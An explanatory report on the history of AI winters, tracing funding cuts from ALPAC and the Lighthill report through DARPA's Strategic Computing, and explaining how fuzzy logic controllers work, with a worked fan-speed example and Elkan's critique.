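# Fuzzy Logic and the AI Winters: What Became of Hyped Techniques When the Money Went

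## What is an AI winter, and what can happen to a technique in one?

An AI winter is a period when funding for work called artificial intelligence (AI), and interest in it, fall sharply. AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things for which people need intelligence. It took its name from a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, New Hampshire. Since then, governments and companies have more than once invested heavily in the field, lost patience and come back years later. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) defines a winter as a time of reduced "funding, interest, and progress". This report's definition leaves out "progress" because people still dispute whether the technical work stopped when the money did.

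Many people say that when funding disappeared in an AI winter, researchers either dropped the techniques they had been promoting or continued with them under new names. Fuzzy logic, expert systems and machine learning are good test cases for this account because each was fashionable at some time and later changed in standing. Testing it first requires a few distinctions.

### Techniques, labels and fields

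A technique is a specific method, such as a list of if-then rules, that one can describe without its trade name. A label is the name under which people fund, publish or sell the technique. A field is a community of researchers with its own conferences, journals, students and jobs.

"Artificial intelligence" began as a label that the mathematician John McCarthy used in a request to the Rockefeller Foundation for money to hold the Dartmouth workshop (Johnson, *The State of the Art*, 1984). The historian Thomas Haigh calls AI an "intellectual brand" in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), though he has said elsewhere that he does not mean the word as an insult. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the brand mostly meant symbolic AI, which works by explicit symbols, rules and search. By June 2023, Haigh wrote in Communications of the ACM, it referred almost exclusively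 to neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. Researchers had been developing neural networks since the 1980s under other names, including "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024).

A technique can also thrive during an AI winter under another name. The Semantic Web, a project that gained momentum in 2001, aimed to make web pages readable to programs using logic and formal vocabularies, which are core methods of symbolic AI. The standard subject classification of computer science nevertheless lists it under information systems. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen gathered sixteen published charts of AI's ups and downs and rescaled each curve to run from +10 to −10. The charts depict 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none of them mentions the Semantic Web. Because the exercise measured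 curves that other people had drawn, it is evidence of how people remember the period, not of how much funding there was. Still, Semantic Web research did boom during the supposed winter, and the charts left it out because it went by another name.

Conventional histories date a first AI winter to 1974–1980. Haigh found that membership of SIGART, the artificial intelligence group within the Association for Computing Machinery, grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership costs little and doesn't fund salaries, so these figures cannot rule out cuts at the large laboratories, but they make it hard to say that the field as a whole shrank.

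### Four possible fates

When a label loses its money, the technique behind it can meet several different ends, and each would leave different evidence.

- It may be renamed, meaning that much the same people or firms continue it under another label. Documents from before and after the change should then describe one method under two names.
- It may be absorbed, and continue as a component of other software or products that no longer mention it. Manuals, patents or source code would have to show the method at work inside them.
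- Users and researchers may have abandoned it. In that case systems go out of service without a successor of the same kind, and publications on the method dry up under every name it has had.
- It may continue under the same name elsewhere, in another country, industry or discipline. Journals, conferences and products that still carry the old label would be enough to establish this.

Any of these four fates could make a technique's name less common, so a decline in the name's use is not enough to tell which one occurred. In Google's count of words in English-language texts, which Haigh reproduces, "expert systems" was as common in the late 1980s as "artificial intelligence", and both fell steeply in the 1990s. An English-language count would also miss South Korea, where, as Haigh notes, AI publications and funding rose steadily while American interest was collapsing.

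To blame lost funding for a change, one must also show that the funding fell first. If a firm dropped a label while funding was still plentiful, lost funding cannot be the reason.

### The three techniques

Fuzzy logic is reasoning in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. At 22°C, for example, "the room is warm" might be true to degree 0.7, rather than simply true or false as in ordinary logic, and a controller can set a fan accordingly. The curve that assigns a degree of warmth to each temperature is called a membership function.

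An expert system is a program that applies if-then rules taken from specialists to a narrow problem. Johnson gives a rule from Mycin, a Stanford program for diagnosing infections: if the patient has a primary infection of the blood, the culture comes from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, then there is "suggestive evidence" that it is bacteroides. Programmers known as knowledge engineers interviewed the specialists, wrote a few hundred such rules, and used test cases to correct them.

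Machine learning methods set a program's parameters from data instead of having people write the rules. For example, a program could learn to recognise an infection by adjusting its parameters until its answers matched the diagnoses in thousands of past cases, without a knowledge engineer having to ask a doctor how to do it. Neural networks are now the dominant kind of machine learning.

### Booms and downturns, 1956 to 2026

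The usual chronology, repeated in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), has one winter in the mid-1970s and another in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Haigh accepts only the later one and says it lasted two decades. The table marks the disagreements. ARPA in the table is the US defense research agency, which became DARPA in 1972.

| Years | Direction | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 to early 1970s | Boom | The Dartmouth workshop; generous ARPA funding for laboratories at MIT and Stanford |
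| 1966 onward | Downturn in one area | A critical report by ALPAC, a US scientific panel; American money for machine translation dries up |
| 1974 to 1980 | Disputed downturn | The mathematician James Lighthill's 1973 report against much of British AI; a US law tying ARPA's money to military needs |
| About 1980 to 1987 | Boom | Expert-system companies; Japan's Fifth Generation computer project; DARPA's Strategic Computing program, from 1983 |
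| Late 1980s to the 1990s, or to about 2010 | Downturn | Collapse of the expert-system market; DARPA turns from AI to high-performance computing |
| 2001 to 2010 | Boom under another label | Semantic Web research |
| 2010s to 2026 | Boom | Neural networks with many layers ("deep learning"), then large language models such as those behind ChatGPT; still under way |

The dates disagree partly because AI covers many techniques with different markets. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe it as a "shifting portfolio of techniques", each with its own cycle of hype and disappointment, so the history of AI as a whole combines many overlapping cycles. Fuzzy logic is hard to fit into any table of AI winters because its largest boom came in Japan, while expert systems were failing in the United States.

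### The 1984 panel and the origin of the phrase

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's US scientific society, held its 1984 conference in Austin, Texas, at the height of the expert-system boom. Johnson, who was there, reports that attendance had grown from about 800 in 1980 to more than 3,000, and that two thirds of the visitors came from outside universities. One exhibitor advertised in its brochure, "We've built a better brain." The programme had tutorials on building expert systems, a panel on handling uncertainty that covered fuzzy logic as one option, and a panel on machine learning. *AAAI 84 schedule* (Allen, 1984), a copy of the programme posted to the Usenet discussion network that June, lists five approaches for the machine-learning panel, none of them neural networks.

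The last session, on Friday 10 August, was titled "The 'Dark Ages' of AI: Can We Avoid Them or Survive Them?" The phrase "AI winter" is a little older than this discussion, although histories often date it to then. According to the description in Allen's copy, posted six weeks earlier, many AI researchers were already "starting to talk about" a coming winter in which research money would dry up. The chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, also credited the phrase to "some" rather than to himself. It played on "nuclear winter", the freezing of the planet that scientists feared after a nuclear war. Someone had asked McDermott, presumably as a joke, whether nuclear winter was what happened when the funding for nuclear weapons stopped.

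*AI Magazine* printed the transcript a year later as *The Dark Ages of AI*, by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985). Drew McDermott asked the audience to imagine the worst case five years later. In this scenario, DARPA's Strategic Computing program has collapsed because its driverless vehicles "fail to roll". The Japanese government has left computing, every start-up has failed, and large companies such as Texas Instruments have lost interest. Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else." McDermott then said that neither this scenario nor a milder version was very likely. He described it to persuade researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public. Haigh judges that by the end of the decade events were unfolding "just as described", though the claim about renaming projects needs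 separate evidence.

Roger Schank, also of Yale and the founder of an AI company, was the gloomiest speaker. When a former student asked whether doomsday was coming, Schank had answered yes. He thought the danger came from large corporations, which were setting up AI groups staffed by people who had read a book on the subject. When those groups disappointed, he expected company presidents to complain at the level of the Secretary of Defense, well above the officials who understood the research. He dismissed the press as "completely and utterly irrelevant". Much of the speech was about young researchers rather than money. They were leaving science to build products, and Schank thought that loss would itself be the dark ages.

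Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, considered outcomes from uninterrupted growth to the collapse McDermott described, and his own forecast was near the optimistic end. He expected a shakeout among makers of AI machines and expert-system companies, with enough successes to keep interest alive, and thought government funding would continue and probably grow. When a questioner recalled that DARPA had run a speech-understanding project from 1970 to 1975 and then cut such work severely, Ohlander put the chances of a repetition at "nil". The shakeout came as he predicted, but DARPA gave up its own autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987.

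B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University foresaw an "AI dusk", in which the bubble would become smaller and less fragile without bursting. Chandrasekaran usually described useful applications as "10% AI and 90% other". They might spin off into a business of their own, as parts of biotechnology had done, and leave AI free to return to research. This is close to a forecast of absorption, and Chandrasekaran regarded it as good news. But Chandrasekaran worried that people had begun to equate AI with expert systems, then expert systems with rules, and finally rules with LISP, the programming language most AI researchers used. Anyone writing a LISP program could then believe they were doing AI, and the field would take the blame for their failures.

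John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had designed the best-known commercial expert system of the day, rejected the session's premise, saying it was not clear to him that people withdraw their support when their expectations are disappointed. He described four mistakes a customer might make: overestimating what the programs could do, underestimating the training needed to build them, assuming that every project would succeed, and assuming that a successful system would never err. In each case, he argued, the customer would learn from the mistake and carry on, provided that some of the systems were useful. An audience member made what looks in hindsight like a strong objection, that much of the big money was going to companies that trained their staff with a book and a tutorial, and that those companies did expect a great deal.

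Later accounts misreport the meeting. Wikipedia's article *AI winter*, as it stood in October 2014, said that Schank and Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, warned the business community there that disappointment would certainly follow. IndiaAI's *Exploring the impact of AI winter in AI history* repeats the claim in nearly the same words, and the Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence's *AI Winter* (2021) credits the two men with the phrase. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), citing a 1993 history by Daniel Crevier, says they applied it to the 1970s. Minsky was not on the panel. He taught an introductory tutorial on the Monday, and he is mentioned in the transcript only because Mitch Waldrop, the panelist from *Science* magazine, had met him at a seminar earlier that week. In 1984 the phrase referred to something that might be coming, and nobody in the transcript calls the 1970s a winter.

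John McDermott was the only panelist who argued at length that disappointment would not cut off the funding, so it is no more accurate to name him in place of Minsky, as some newer summaries do. Schank's version left out the press, although the story is often told with a "chain reaction" in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press and then to funders.

Participants also discussed what to call themselves and their work, well before funding disappeared. A mathematician in the audience, who had lived through a glut of PhDs in the late 1960s, passed on the advice to "find what else to call yourself" and recommended "computer scientist". Another audience member worked for a Fortune 50 company with a four-person AI group. Schank said he would be more comfortable if the company claimed only to have some smart programmers working on hard problems. The speaker replied that it was already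 moving from "expert systems" to "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI" altogether, to keep expectations down. Schank answered only that he wished he could check in two years how that had worked out. The evidence for this renaming is one unnamed speaker's account of one small group. But it dates from the middle of the boom, when an AI label attracted money, so a loss of funding cannot explain the renaming.

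## When did AI funding fall, and by how much?

Testing whether lost funding made people give up a technique or its name requires the dates and amounts of the cuts. Both are hard to establish because AI often had no separate budget line. In the 1960s, for instance, ARPA paid for much of MIT's AI research through Project MAC, whose main purpose was to let many people share one computer. AI took about a third of the project's $2.3 million a year, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing. The best yearly figures cover machine translation up to 1965 and American AI research from 1984 to 1988. For the years between, historians rely mostly on memories, membership lists and what happened to particular laboratories.

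### Machine translation after the ALPAC report

Machine translation was the first part of the field to lose its backers. The US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) had supported it since the 1950s, mainly hoping to translate Russian documents into English quickly and cheaply. In 1963 the NSF's director asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice on behalf of all three agencies. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

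The committee saw no practical case for more work on machine translation. The employment service in Washington had about 500 translators on its rolls and no requests for a full-time translator. People also had to correct the machines' output before anyone could use it. At Georgetown University, which ran one of the largest projects, the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary ones. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that the committee was too sceptical to advocate further spending on machine translation.

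An appendix to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) lists agency spending up to 1965 as $11.9 million from the armed services, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA, a total of $19.8 million. Histories often repeat that total, but Hutchins (*ALPAC*, 1996) argues that American research on machine translation probably received only $12–13 million. The $19.8 million includes $59,000 for the committee itself, almost $1.4 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that had little to do with translation, and Air Force grants, of which as much as two thirds may have gone on computer equipment.

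Funding fluctuated well before the committee reported. The Air Force, the largest backer, spent $1.5 million in 1959, $561,000 in 1962, $2.045 million in 1964 and $680,000 in 1965. The last drop is weak evidence of a loss of faith, because 1964 was an exceptional year and the Air Force still spent more in 1965 than in 1962 or 1963. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962. Other projects continued after the report, at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975. Hutchins nevertheless blames ALPAC for ending substantial American funding for some twenty years. The committee's figures stop in 1965, so they don't show how far spending fell afterwards.

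ALPAC wanted some funding to continue. Someone at the Academy feared that agencies would take the report as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as well as machine translation. Pierce therefore proposed spending $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics at four or five research centres. That was more than the agencies' average yearly spending on machine translation, which was under $2 million even by ALPAC's total. But no money had been set aside for the proposal, and Harvey Brooks, who forwarded it in July 1966, wrote that his committee had not weighed it against the NSF's other programs.

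### Britain and the Lighthill report

The British downturn began with a dispute about one laboratory. In 1972 the Science Research Council, which funded university research, asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill for a personal review of AI. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the review's specific purpose was to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. Because Lighthill was an outsider and his review was commissioned for that purpose, it is poor evidence that British scientists in general had lost confidence in the field.

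The council published the review in 1973, together with comments from other scientists, including Michie. Lighthill sorted AI research into three classes. The first, "advanced automation", covered practical tasks such as reading printed characters or guiding missiles. Research in the second class used programs to model the brain and behaviour. In the third, a "bridge" between the other two, people built robots and other general-purpose systems in the hope of founding a single science of machine intelligence. Lighthill approved of the automation and the brain research, and expected both to merge with established disciplines within 25 years. He thought the bridge work had failed and expected people to abandon it.

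Lighthill's main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities multiplies with each step a program looks ahead. With thirty choices at every move, a program that looks ten moves ahead faces about 590 trillion sequences. Rules of thumb can reduce the search, but Lighthill argued that people had to supply them in detail for each narrow problem, so success with toy examples would not carry over to the real world. John McCarthy, who debated Lighthill in London in May 1973, later replied that AI researchers had recognised the problem from the beginning.

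In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) uses the Lighthill affair to study how scientists understand the relation between research and practical applications. Lighthill's classes suit that approach, since he supported work that served a definite use or an existing science, and opposed work justified mainly by the promise of general intelligence. Haigh draws on Agar's analysis to argue that AI researchers had blurred the line between particular programs and intelligence in general. This let them present narrow results as steps towards general intelligence, but it also made all their work vulnerable to a critic who denied the connection.

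It is uncertain how much money British AI lost. The usual evidence for a collapse is that only Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex continued AI research. But this counts universities rather than grants, and it includes the one the council had wanted to cut. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983, so on the conventional account the British downturn lasted about ten years.

### American defense money in the 1970s

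In the United States, the pressure began before Lighthill wrote his report. The National Research Council dates the start to 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Haigh points instead to a 1973 law that applied the restriction to ARPA. Lawrence Roberts became director of the agency's computing office in 1969 and set up a formal AI program with its own budget line. Officials then had to justify that line to the Pentagon and Congress, and they asked researchers for interim reports and more tangible results.

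Historians disagree about whether the laboratories also received less money. According to an essay in Technology's Stories, ARPA began to cut AI funding around 1970 because the field's pioneers had made promises they could not keep. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, later recalled talk at DARPA of teaching some of the pioneers a lesson by cutting their contracts of $2 million a year "to almost nothing". But the National Research Council concluded that the flow of money to Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "cease or even diminish much". The Council relied mainly on published accounts and interviews and made little use of agency records, although its interviewees included several leaders of AI research centres, who would probably have remembered a severe cut.

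Some lines of AI research certainly lost funding. After the Lighthill report, the Defense Department set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI program, and DARPA then moved funds out of robotics. This hurt SRI, a Californian research institute that had committed heavily to robots. Haigh recounts in Communications of the ACM that Peter Hart, an SRI researcher, became known for his work on expert systems after the robotics money ran out.

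Research on understanding speech lost funding too. Roberts committed $3 million a year to it for five years from 1971 and intended to fund it for another five. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system came close to the original targets and may have exceeded them, but nobody had settled the test details in advance. Some DARPA managers judged the program a failure, and the agency let it end after the first five years.

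Haigh argues that there was no first AI winter because the field as a whole grew despite these losses. Membership of SIGART roughly doubled between 1969 and 1973, then almost tripled by mid-1978. It grew by about 19% a year before the supposed winter and 23% a year during it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), SIGART's parent body, grew by less than half over the same nine years, and by the end one ACM member in eleven belonged to SIGART. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977, and in 1979 the community founded its own national society, the AAAI.

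But many of these members may have had no AI grant to lose. The group's bulletin later described part of the American AI community as a "diffuse set" of people in other fields who thought the subject might be relevant to them. Haigh concedes that any DARPA slowdown would have hit a few elite laboratories hardest, and their members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. This would explain why so many insiders remember an AI winter during a decade of growth. The membership figures are also compatible with a fall in funding per researcher, which would have happened even if budgets had stayed flat while the number of researchers rose.

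### The public money of the 1980s

Governments began funding AI on a large scale again in the early 1980s, and fear of Japanese competition was a major reason. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside a commonly cited $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to produce computers that could converse, translate and reason. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher who did most to promote expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in television sets and motorcycles, and called for "a kind of space shuttle program" in response. Britain began the Alvey programme in 1983 with £350 million, but AI received only part of that because the programme also funded work on microchips and software engineering.

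DARPA announced Strategic Computing in the same year and committed $1 billion to it over a planned ten years. By the end of 1985 the agency had spent over $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions, according to Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. The program covered new chips and parallel computers as well as AI. The National Research Council gives these figures for AI research, in millions of dollars:

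| Year | All federal agencies | The same, without Strategic Computing | DARPA's basic research only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 105.6 | 56.6 | 21.6 |
| 1985 | 157.1 | 94.1 | 34.1 |
| 1986 | 252 | 136 | 41 |
| 1987 | 257 | 165 | 44 |
| 1988 | 274 | 159 | 36 |

Federal AI funding had not fallen by 1988, when it was more than two and a half times its 1984 level. After 1986, however, it rose only slightly faster than inflation. In 1988, DARPA cut its funding for basic AI research by $8 million, while agencies outside the Defense Department raised theirs by slightly more.

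University laboratories also received less of the boom's funding than the totals suggest. DARPA committed about 60% of Strategic Computing's funds to industry, and more than twenty of the thirty main contractors for software and AI were established defense firms. The National Research Council adds that the budget categories for such programs were somewhat arbitrary and open to political influence, so small year-to-year changes may reflect bookkeeping.

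### The downturn after 1986

Strategic Computing's best-known casualty was its autonomous land vehicle, which DARPA dropped at the end of 1987. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director when the program began, had believed that demanding applications would pull new technology out of the laboratories. But work on the vehicle started at the same time as the research that was supposed to supply it, so the contractor, Martin Marietta, had to begin with existing components. Its engineers then avoided many of the newer ideas because they feared failing in a public demonstration. Roland and Shiman conclude that the vehicle stifled technology and used money that DARPA might have better spent on the underlying research.

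Jack Schwartz took over DARPA's computing office in November 1987. He dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply, and the agency soon made high-performance computing its priority. The federal totals are a poor measure of those cuts because they end with US fiscal year 1988, which began in October 1987, before Schwartz arrived.

The next figures are from the 1990s and use different categories. DARPA's budget for information sciences, which included its basic AI research, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a drop of 37% before adjusting for inflation. In 1995 the agency also spent roughly $60 million on an applied program in intelligent systems and software. None of these figures can be compared with the $187 million that DARPA spent on AI in 1988, so they don't show how much its AI funding fell after that year. Some lines of work kept their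 funding, including speech recognition, which DARPA began funding on a large scale again in 1984 and continued to fund well into the late 1990s.

The makers of Lisp machines were in trouble while federal spending was still rising. They sold expensive workstations with processors designed to run the LISP language efficiently, and two of the companies had grown out of MIT. By 1987 customers could run LISP on ordinary workstations from firms such as Sun Microsystems, some of which were as powerful and much cheaper. A market worth about half a billion dollars collapsed within a year, and most of the specialist firms had failed by the early 1990s. The National Research Council describes this market as clearly tied to Strategic Computing, but competition from cheaper hardware explains the timing of the collapse better than a loss of public money does. Customers who replaced a Lisp machine with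 a Sun workstation could still do AI work, so the techniques declined less than the failure of these firms suggests.

Private investment in AI software also dried up. In *Between the Booms*, a later article in Communications of the ACM, Haigh writes that nobody wanted to finance AI start-ups once sales of their products and services slumped. Many customers had found expert systems too demanding to maintain. These investors were reacting to a disappointing market, which their withdrawal then made worse.

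Attendance at AI conferences took much longer to recover. Haigh reports in the same article that combined attendance fell sharply from its 1986 peak, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Part of that fall could have come from companies that stopped sending people, since Haigh notes that by 1984 the AAAI meeting was "starting to feel like a trade show".

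The recovery is also hard to interpret because attendees in the 2010s were spread across about a dozen meetings on subjects such as robots, computer vision and neural networks, whereas two general conferences had once dominated. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that established professors left for other subjects in large numbers. Grants did become harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers.

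Most of this evidence comes from the United States. South Korea had no such downturn. Japan opened a national laboratory for fuzzy logic in 1989 and kept its Fifth Generation project going until 1992, although the project missed its main goals.

### How deep and how long?

Conference attendance peaked in 1986 and the Lisp machine market collapsed in 1987, but federal AI spending was higher in 1988 than in any of the previous four years. These dates don't fit the explanation that government cuts caused the industry's decline in the late 1980s, since customers and conference visitors began to leave first. Federal cuts may have deepened the slump between 1989 and 1991, but neither of the two sets of figures covers those years.

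Estimates of how long the decline lasted vary just as much. Attendance took about 25 years to return to its peak, while DARPA's information sciences budget fell over five years in the 1990s and may have started falling earlier.

Most Lisp machine makers lost their whole business, and DARPA's information sciences budget fell by a little over a third. Over roughly the same period, the number of AI-related patents issued annually in the United States rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Changes in the patent office's rules on algorithms account for some of the increase. The National Research Council took the rest as a sign that companies were building AI techniques into larger systems, from cars to manufacturing lines, instead of selling them as separate products.

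## How does fuzzy logic work, and was it what made fuzzy products succeed?

While the American market for expert systems was collapsing, manufacturers were putting fuzzy logic into cameras, car transmissions and household appliances. Its future depended partly on what it contributed to those products. If they needed fuzzy logic to work, firms would have to keep using it even if they stopped mentioning it, but firms could drop both the method and the name if the products had succeeded for other reasons.

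In *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, Elkan (1994) argued that the logic was not essential to the success of fuzzy products. *IEEE Expert*, a magazine about applied AI, printed the article with fifteen replies, most from fuzzy logic researchers. Control engineers, who design systems that hold machines at a desired speed, temperature or position, raised other objections at about the same time.

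### Fuzzy sets and membership functions

Lotfi Zadeh, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, and already a leading theorist of control systems, introduced the idea in a 1965 paper, "Fuzzy Sets". In 1962, according to *From Fuzzy Logic to Expert Systems* (Gaines and Shaw, 1985), he had argued that conventional mathematics was inadequate for biological systems and called for a "mathematics of fuzzy or cloudy quantities". Zadeh knew that "fuzzy" was pejorative, but could think of no more accurate description of a class without sharp boundaries.

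A fuzzy set is a class to which things can belong by degrees, and its membership function gives the degree for each thing. For room temperatures, a designer might let "warm" rise in a straight line from 0 at 15°C to 1 at 25°C and then fall to 0 at 30°C. "Hot" might rise from 0 at 25°C to 1 at 35°C. A room at 26°C is then warm to degree 0.8 and hot to degree 0.1. The two degrees need not add up to 1, and the designer is free to choose different curves.

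Zadeh gave three rules for combining degrees:

- The degree of "A and B" is the smaller of the two degrees (min).
- The degree of "A or B" is the larger of the two (max).
- The degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A (1 − x).

At 26°C, "warm and hot" therefore has degree 0.1, "warm or hot" 0.8 and "not warm" 0.2. When every statement is either true (1) or false (0), the three rules give the same answers as ordinary logic. Some of its laws fail for degrees in between. In ordinary logic, "warm or not warm" is always true (the law of excluded middle) and "warm and not warm" is always false, but at 26°C they have degrees 0.8 and 0.2. Fuzzy logicians accept both results because they want to describe rooms that are partly warm.

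The literature on fuzzy sets grew quickly, even through the supposed first AI winter. Gaines and Shaw count 2 papers in 1965 and more than 220 in 1975, and the total reached about 1,400 by 1979. Some of Zadeh's fellow theorists were hostile. Rudolf Kalman, one of the best known, wrote that one could criticise the proposals "severely, ferociously, even brutally" on technical grounds, and suggested that a permissive political climate in the United States had encouraged Zadeh.

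### Degrees of truth and probabilities

A degree of truth of 0.5 is different from a 50% chance. A probability applies to a statement that is either true or false when we do not know which. Didier Dubois, Henri Prade and Philippe Smets explained the difference in their reply to Elkan, using the example of a man who is 1.75 metres tall. In some contexts he might be tall to degree 0.5, even though we know his exact height.

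The two kinds of number also combine differently. A tossed coin has a probability of 0.5 of landing heads and 0.5 of landing tails, but the probability that it does both is 0. The probability that it lands heads and does not land tails is 0.5. The individual probabilities are 0.5 in both cases, so no rule that uses only those numbers, such as min, can give the right answer for both. In general, the probability of "A and B" can be as high as the smaller of the two probabilities and as low as their sum minus 1 (or zero, if that is negative).

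Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, of the University of Western Australia, used this to attack fuzzy logic. In their example, John Doe's plane has crashed and nobody knows whether there are survivors. If "John Doe is alive" gets the value 0.5, then "John Doe is dead" also gets 0.5, and by the min rule so does "John Doe is both dead and alive", which no sensible person would accept. But being alive is all or nothing here, so the 0.5 represents ignorance, which the min rule was never meant to handle. The example is a good argument against using fuzzy logic for uncertainty in general, but not against using it for properties such as warmth or height.

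deSilva and Attikiouzel went further and held that a machine must use probability theory if it is to reason as people do. They relied on an argument by the physicist Richard Cox that any other numerical system leads to contradictions. Elkan disagreed with them, since neither people nor machines always need formal rigour to act successfully. He also doubted that partial truth and uncertainty were as distinct as Dubois, Prade and Smets supposed. The degree to which a height of 1.80 metres is "tall" might itself be a probability, namely the chance that somebody would describe a person of that height as tall.

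Researchers on fuzzy sets handled uncertainty with a separate method, possibility theory, which Zadeh proposed in 1978. If all we know about John is that he is tall, the membership curve for "tall" can rank his possible heights from most to least plausible. Dubois, Prade and Smets stress that the rules for combining values are weaker in this theory. The possibility of "A or B" is still the larger of the two values, but the smaller value is only an upper limit on the possibility of "A and B". They therefore agreed with their critics that the min rule cannot handle uncertainty in general.

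### A fan controller, step by step

A simple controller for a fan could have two rules. If the room is warm, run at 40% of full speed; if the room is hot, run at 90%. The controller reads the temperature and uses the membership curves to find how warm and how hot the room is. These degrees become the weights of the two rules, and the controller sets the fan to the weighted average of their speeds. At 26°C the calculation is:

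(0.8 × 40 + 0.1 × 90) ÷ (0.8 + 0.1) = 41 ÷ 0.9 = 45.6%

At 29°C the room is warm only to degree 0.2 and hot to degree 0.4, so the second rule counts for more:

(0.2 × 40 + 0.4 × 90) ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 44 ÷ 0.6 = 73.3%

Repeating the calculation for each degree from 25°C to 30°C gives these speeds:

| Temperature | Warm | Hot | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25°C | 1.0 | 0.0 | 40% |
| 26°C | 0.8 | 0.1 | 45.6% |
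| 27°C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 52.5% |
| 28°C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 61.4% |
| 29°C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 73.3% |
| 30°C | 0.0 | 0.5 | 90% |

Two rules are enough to make the fan speed up gradually, whereas a program that switched speeds at a fixed temperature would change the fan's speed abruptly. The weight of a rule with two conditions is the smaller of their degrees. If the air at 26°C is humid to degree 0.5, the rule "if warm and humid, run at 60%" has a weight of 0.5.

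The Japanese researchers Takagi and Sugeno published this version of fuzzy control in 1985. In an older version, by Ebrahim Mamdani of Queen Mary College in London, the outputs are fuzzy too. Its rules would be "if warm, run at medium speed" and "if hot, run fast", with membership curves for "medium" and "fast". At 26°C the controller clips the "medium" curve at a height of 0.8 and the "fast" curve at 0.1. It merges the clipped curves by taking the higher one at each speed. The last step, called defuzzification, turns the merged shape into a single number, usually the centre of its area.

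The two methods give similar answers. If "medium" is a triangle from 30% to 50% and "fast" is a triangle from 80% to 100%, Mamdani's method sets the fan to 48.3% at 26°C and 72% at 29°C. Mamdani's method lets the designer write entire rules in words, but the designer has more curves to adjust and the controller has to do more arithmetic.

### The steam engine

Mamdani's method began as a by-product of research on machine learning. In 1974 he and Seto Assilian wanted to see whether a program could learn to control a real machine, so they used a small steam engine instead of a simulation. The program started with no knowledge and had not learned a useful strategy by the time the engine ran out of water. Brian Gaines had met the same problem in simulations and solved it by giving the program a rough strategy to start from. Mamdani and Assilian did the same, using Zadeh's methods to turn verbal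 instructions into the starting strategy.

One of their rules is that the controller should cut the heat by a large amount when the pressure is well above its target and not falling quickly. Gaines and Shaw report that the rules "compared favorably" with a carefully tuned PID controller, the standard device in industry. A PID controller sets its output from the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. When Mamdani and Assilian let their program go on learning from the verbal rules, it found only worse strategies. They lost interest in the learning and began to study why such vague rules worked so well.

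Gaines and Shaw dedicated their paper to Zadeh, so theirs is a friendly account, but they report that other teams repeated the result over the next ten years in many countries and on many processes, including pig-iron smelting, where people had thought effective automatic control impossible. Mamdani later got the learning to work, with two other colleagues, by adding rules for changing the rules.

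It was hard from the beginning to say how much of this success was due to fuzzy logic. Gaines and Shaw quote instructions from a training manual for lime-kiln operators, who were to raise the fan speed and the fuel rate when the burning zone was "slightly low" in temperature. People had been using vague rules like this to pass on their skills long before fuzzy controllers existed. In 1980, Mamdani and a colleague wrote that Waterman's work on rule-based decision making had inspired fuzzy control as much as Zadeh's theory had.

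### Elkan's theorem

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, presented the first version of his argument at the AAAI conference in 1993. He began by showing mathematically that if fuzzy logic uses min, max and 1 − x, and any two statements equivalent in classical logic must have the same degree of truth, then only two degrees are possible and fuzzy logic reduces to classical logic.

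Elkan proved this with two ways of writing "if A, then B":

- not (A and not B)
- B or (not A and not B)

In classical logic, "not (A and not B)" and "B or (not A and not B)" are true in exactly the same cases. Now let A be true to degree 0.3 and B to degree 0.5, so that "not A" has degree 0.7 and "not B" has degree 0.5. "And" takes the smaller degree, so "A and not B" has degree 0.3, and the first statement, which negates it, has degree 0.7. "Not A and not B" has degree 0.5. "Or" takes the larger degree, and B is also 0.5, so the second statement has degree 0.5. Two statements that ought to be equivalent therefore have different degrees of truth.

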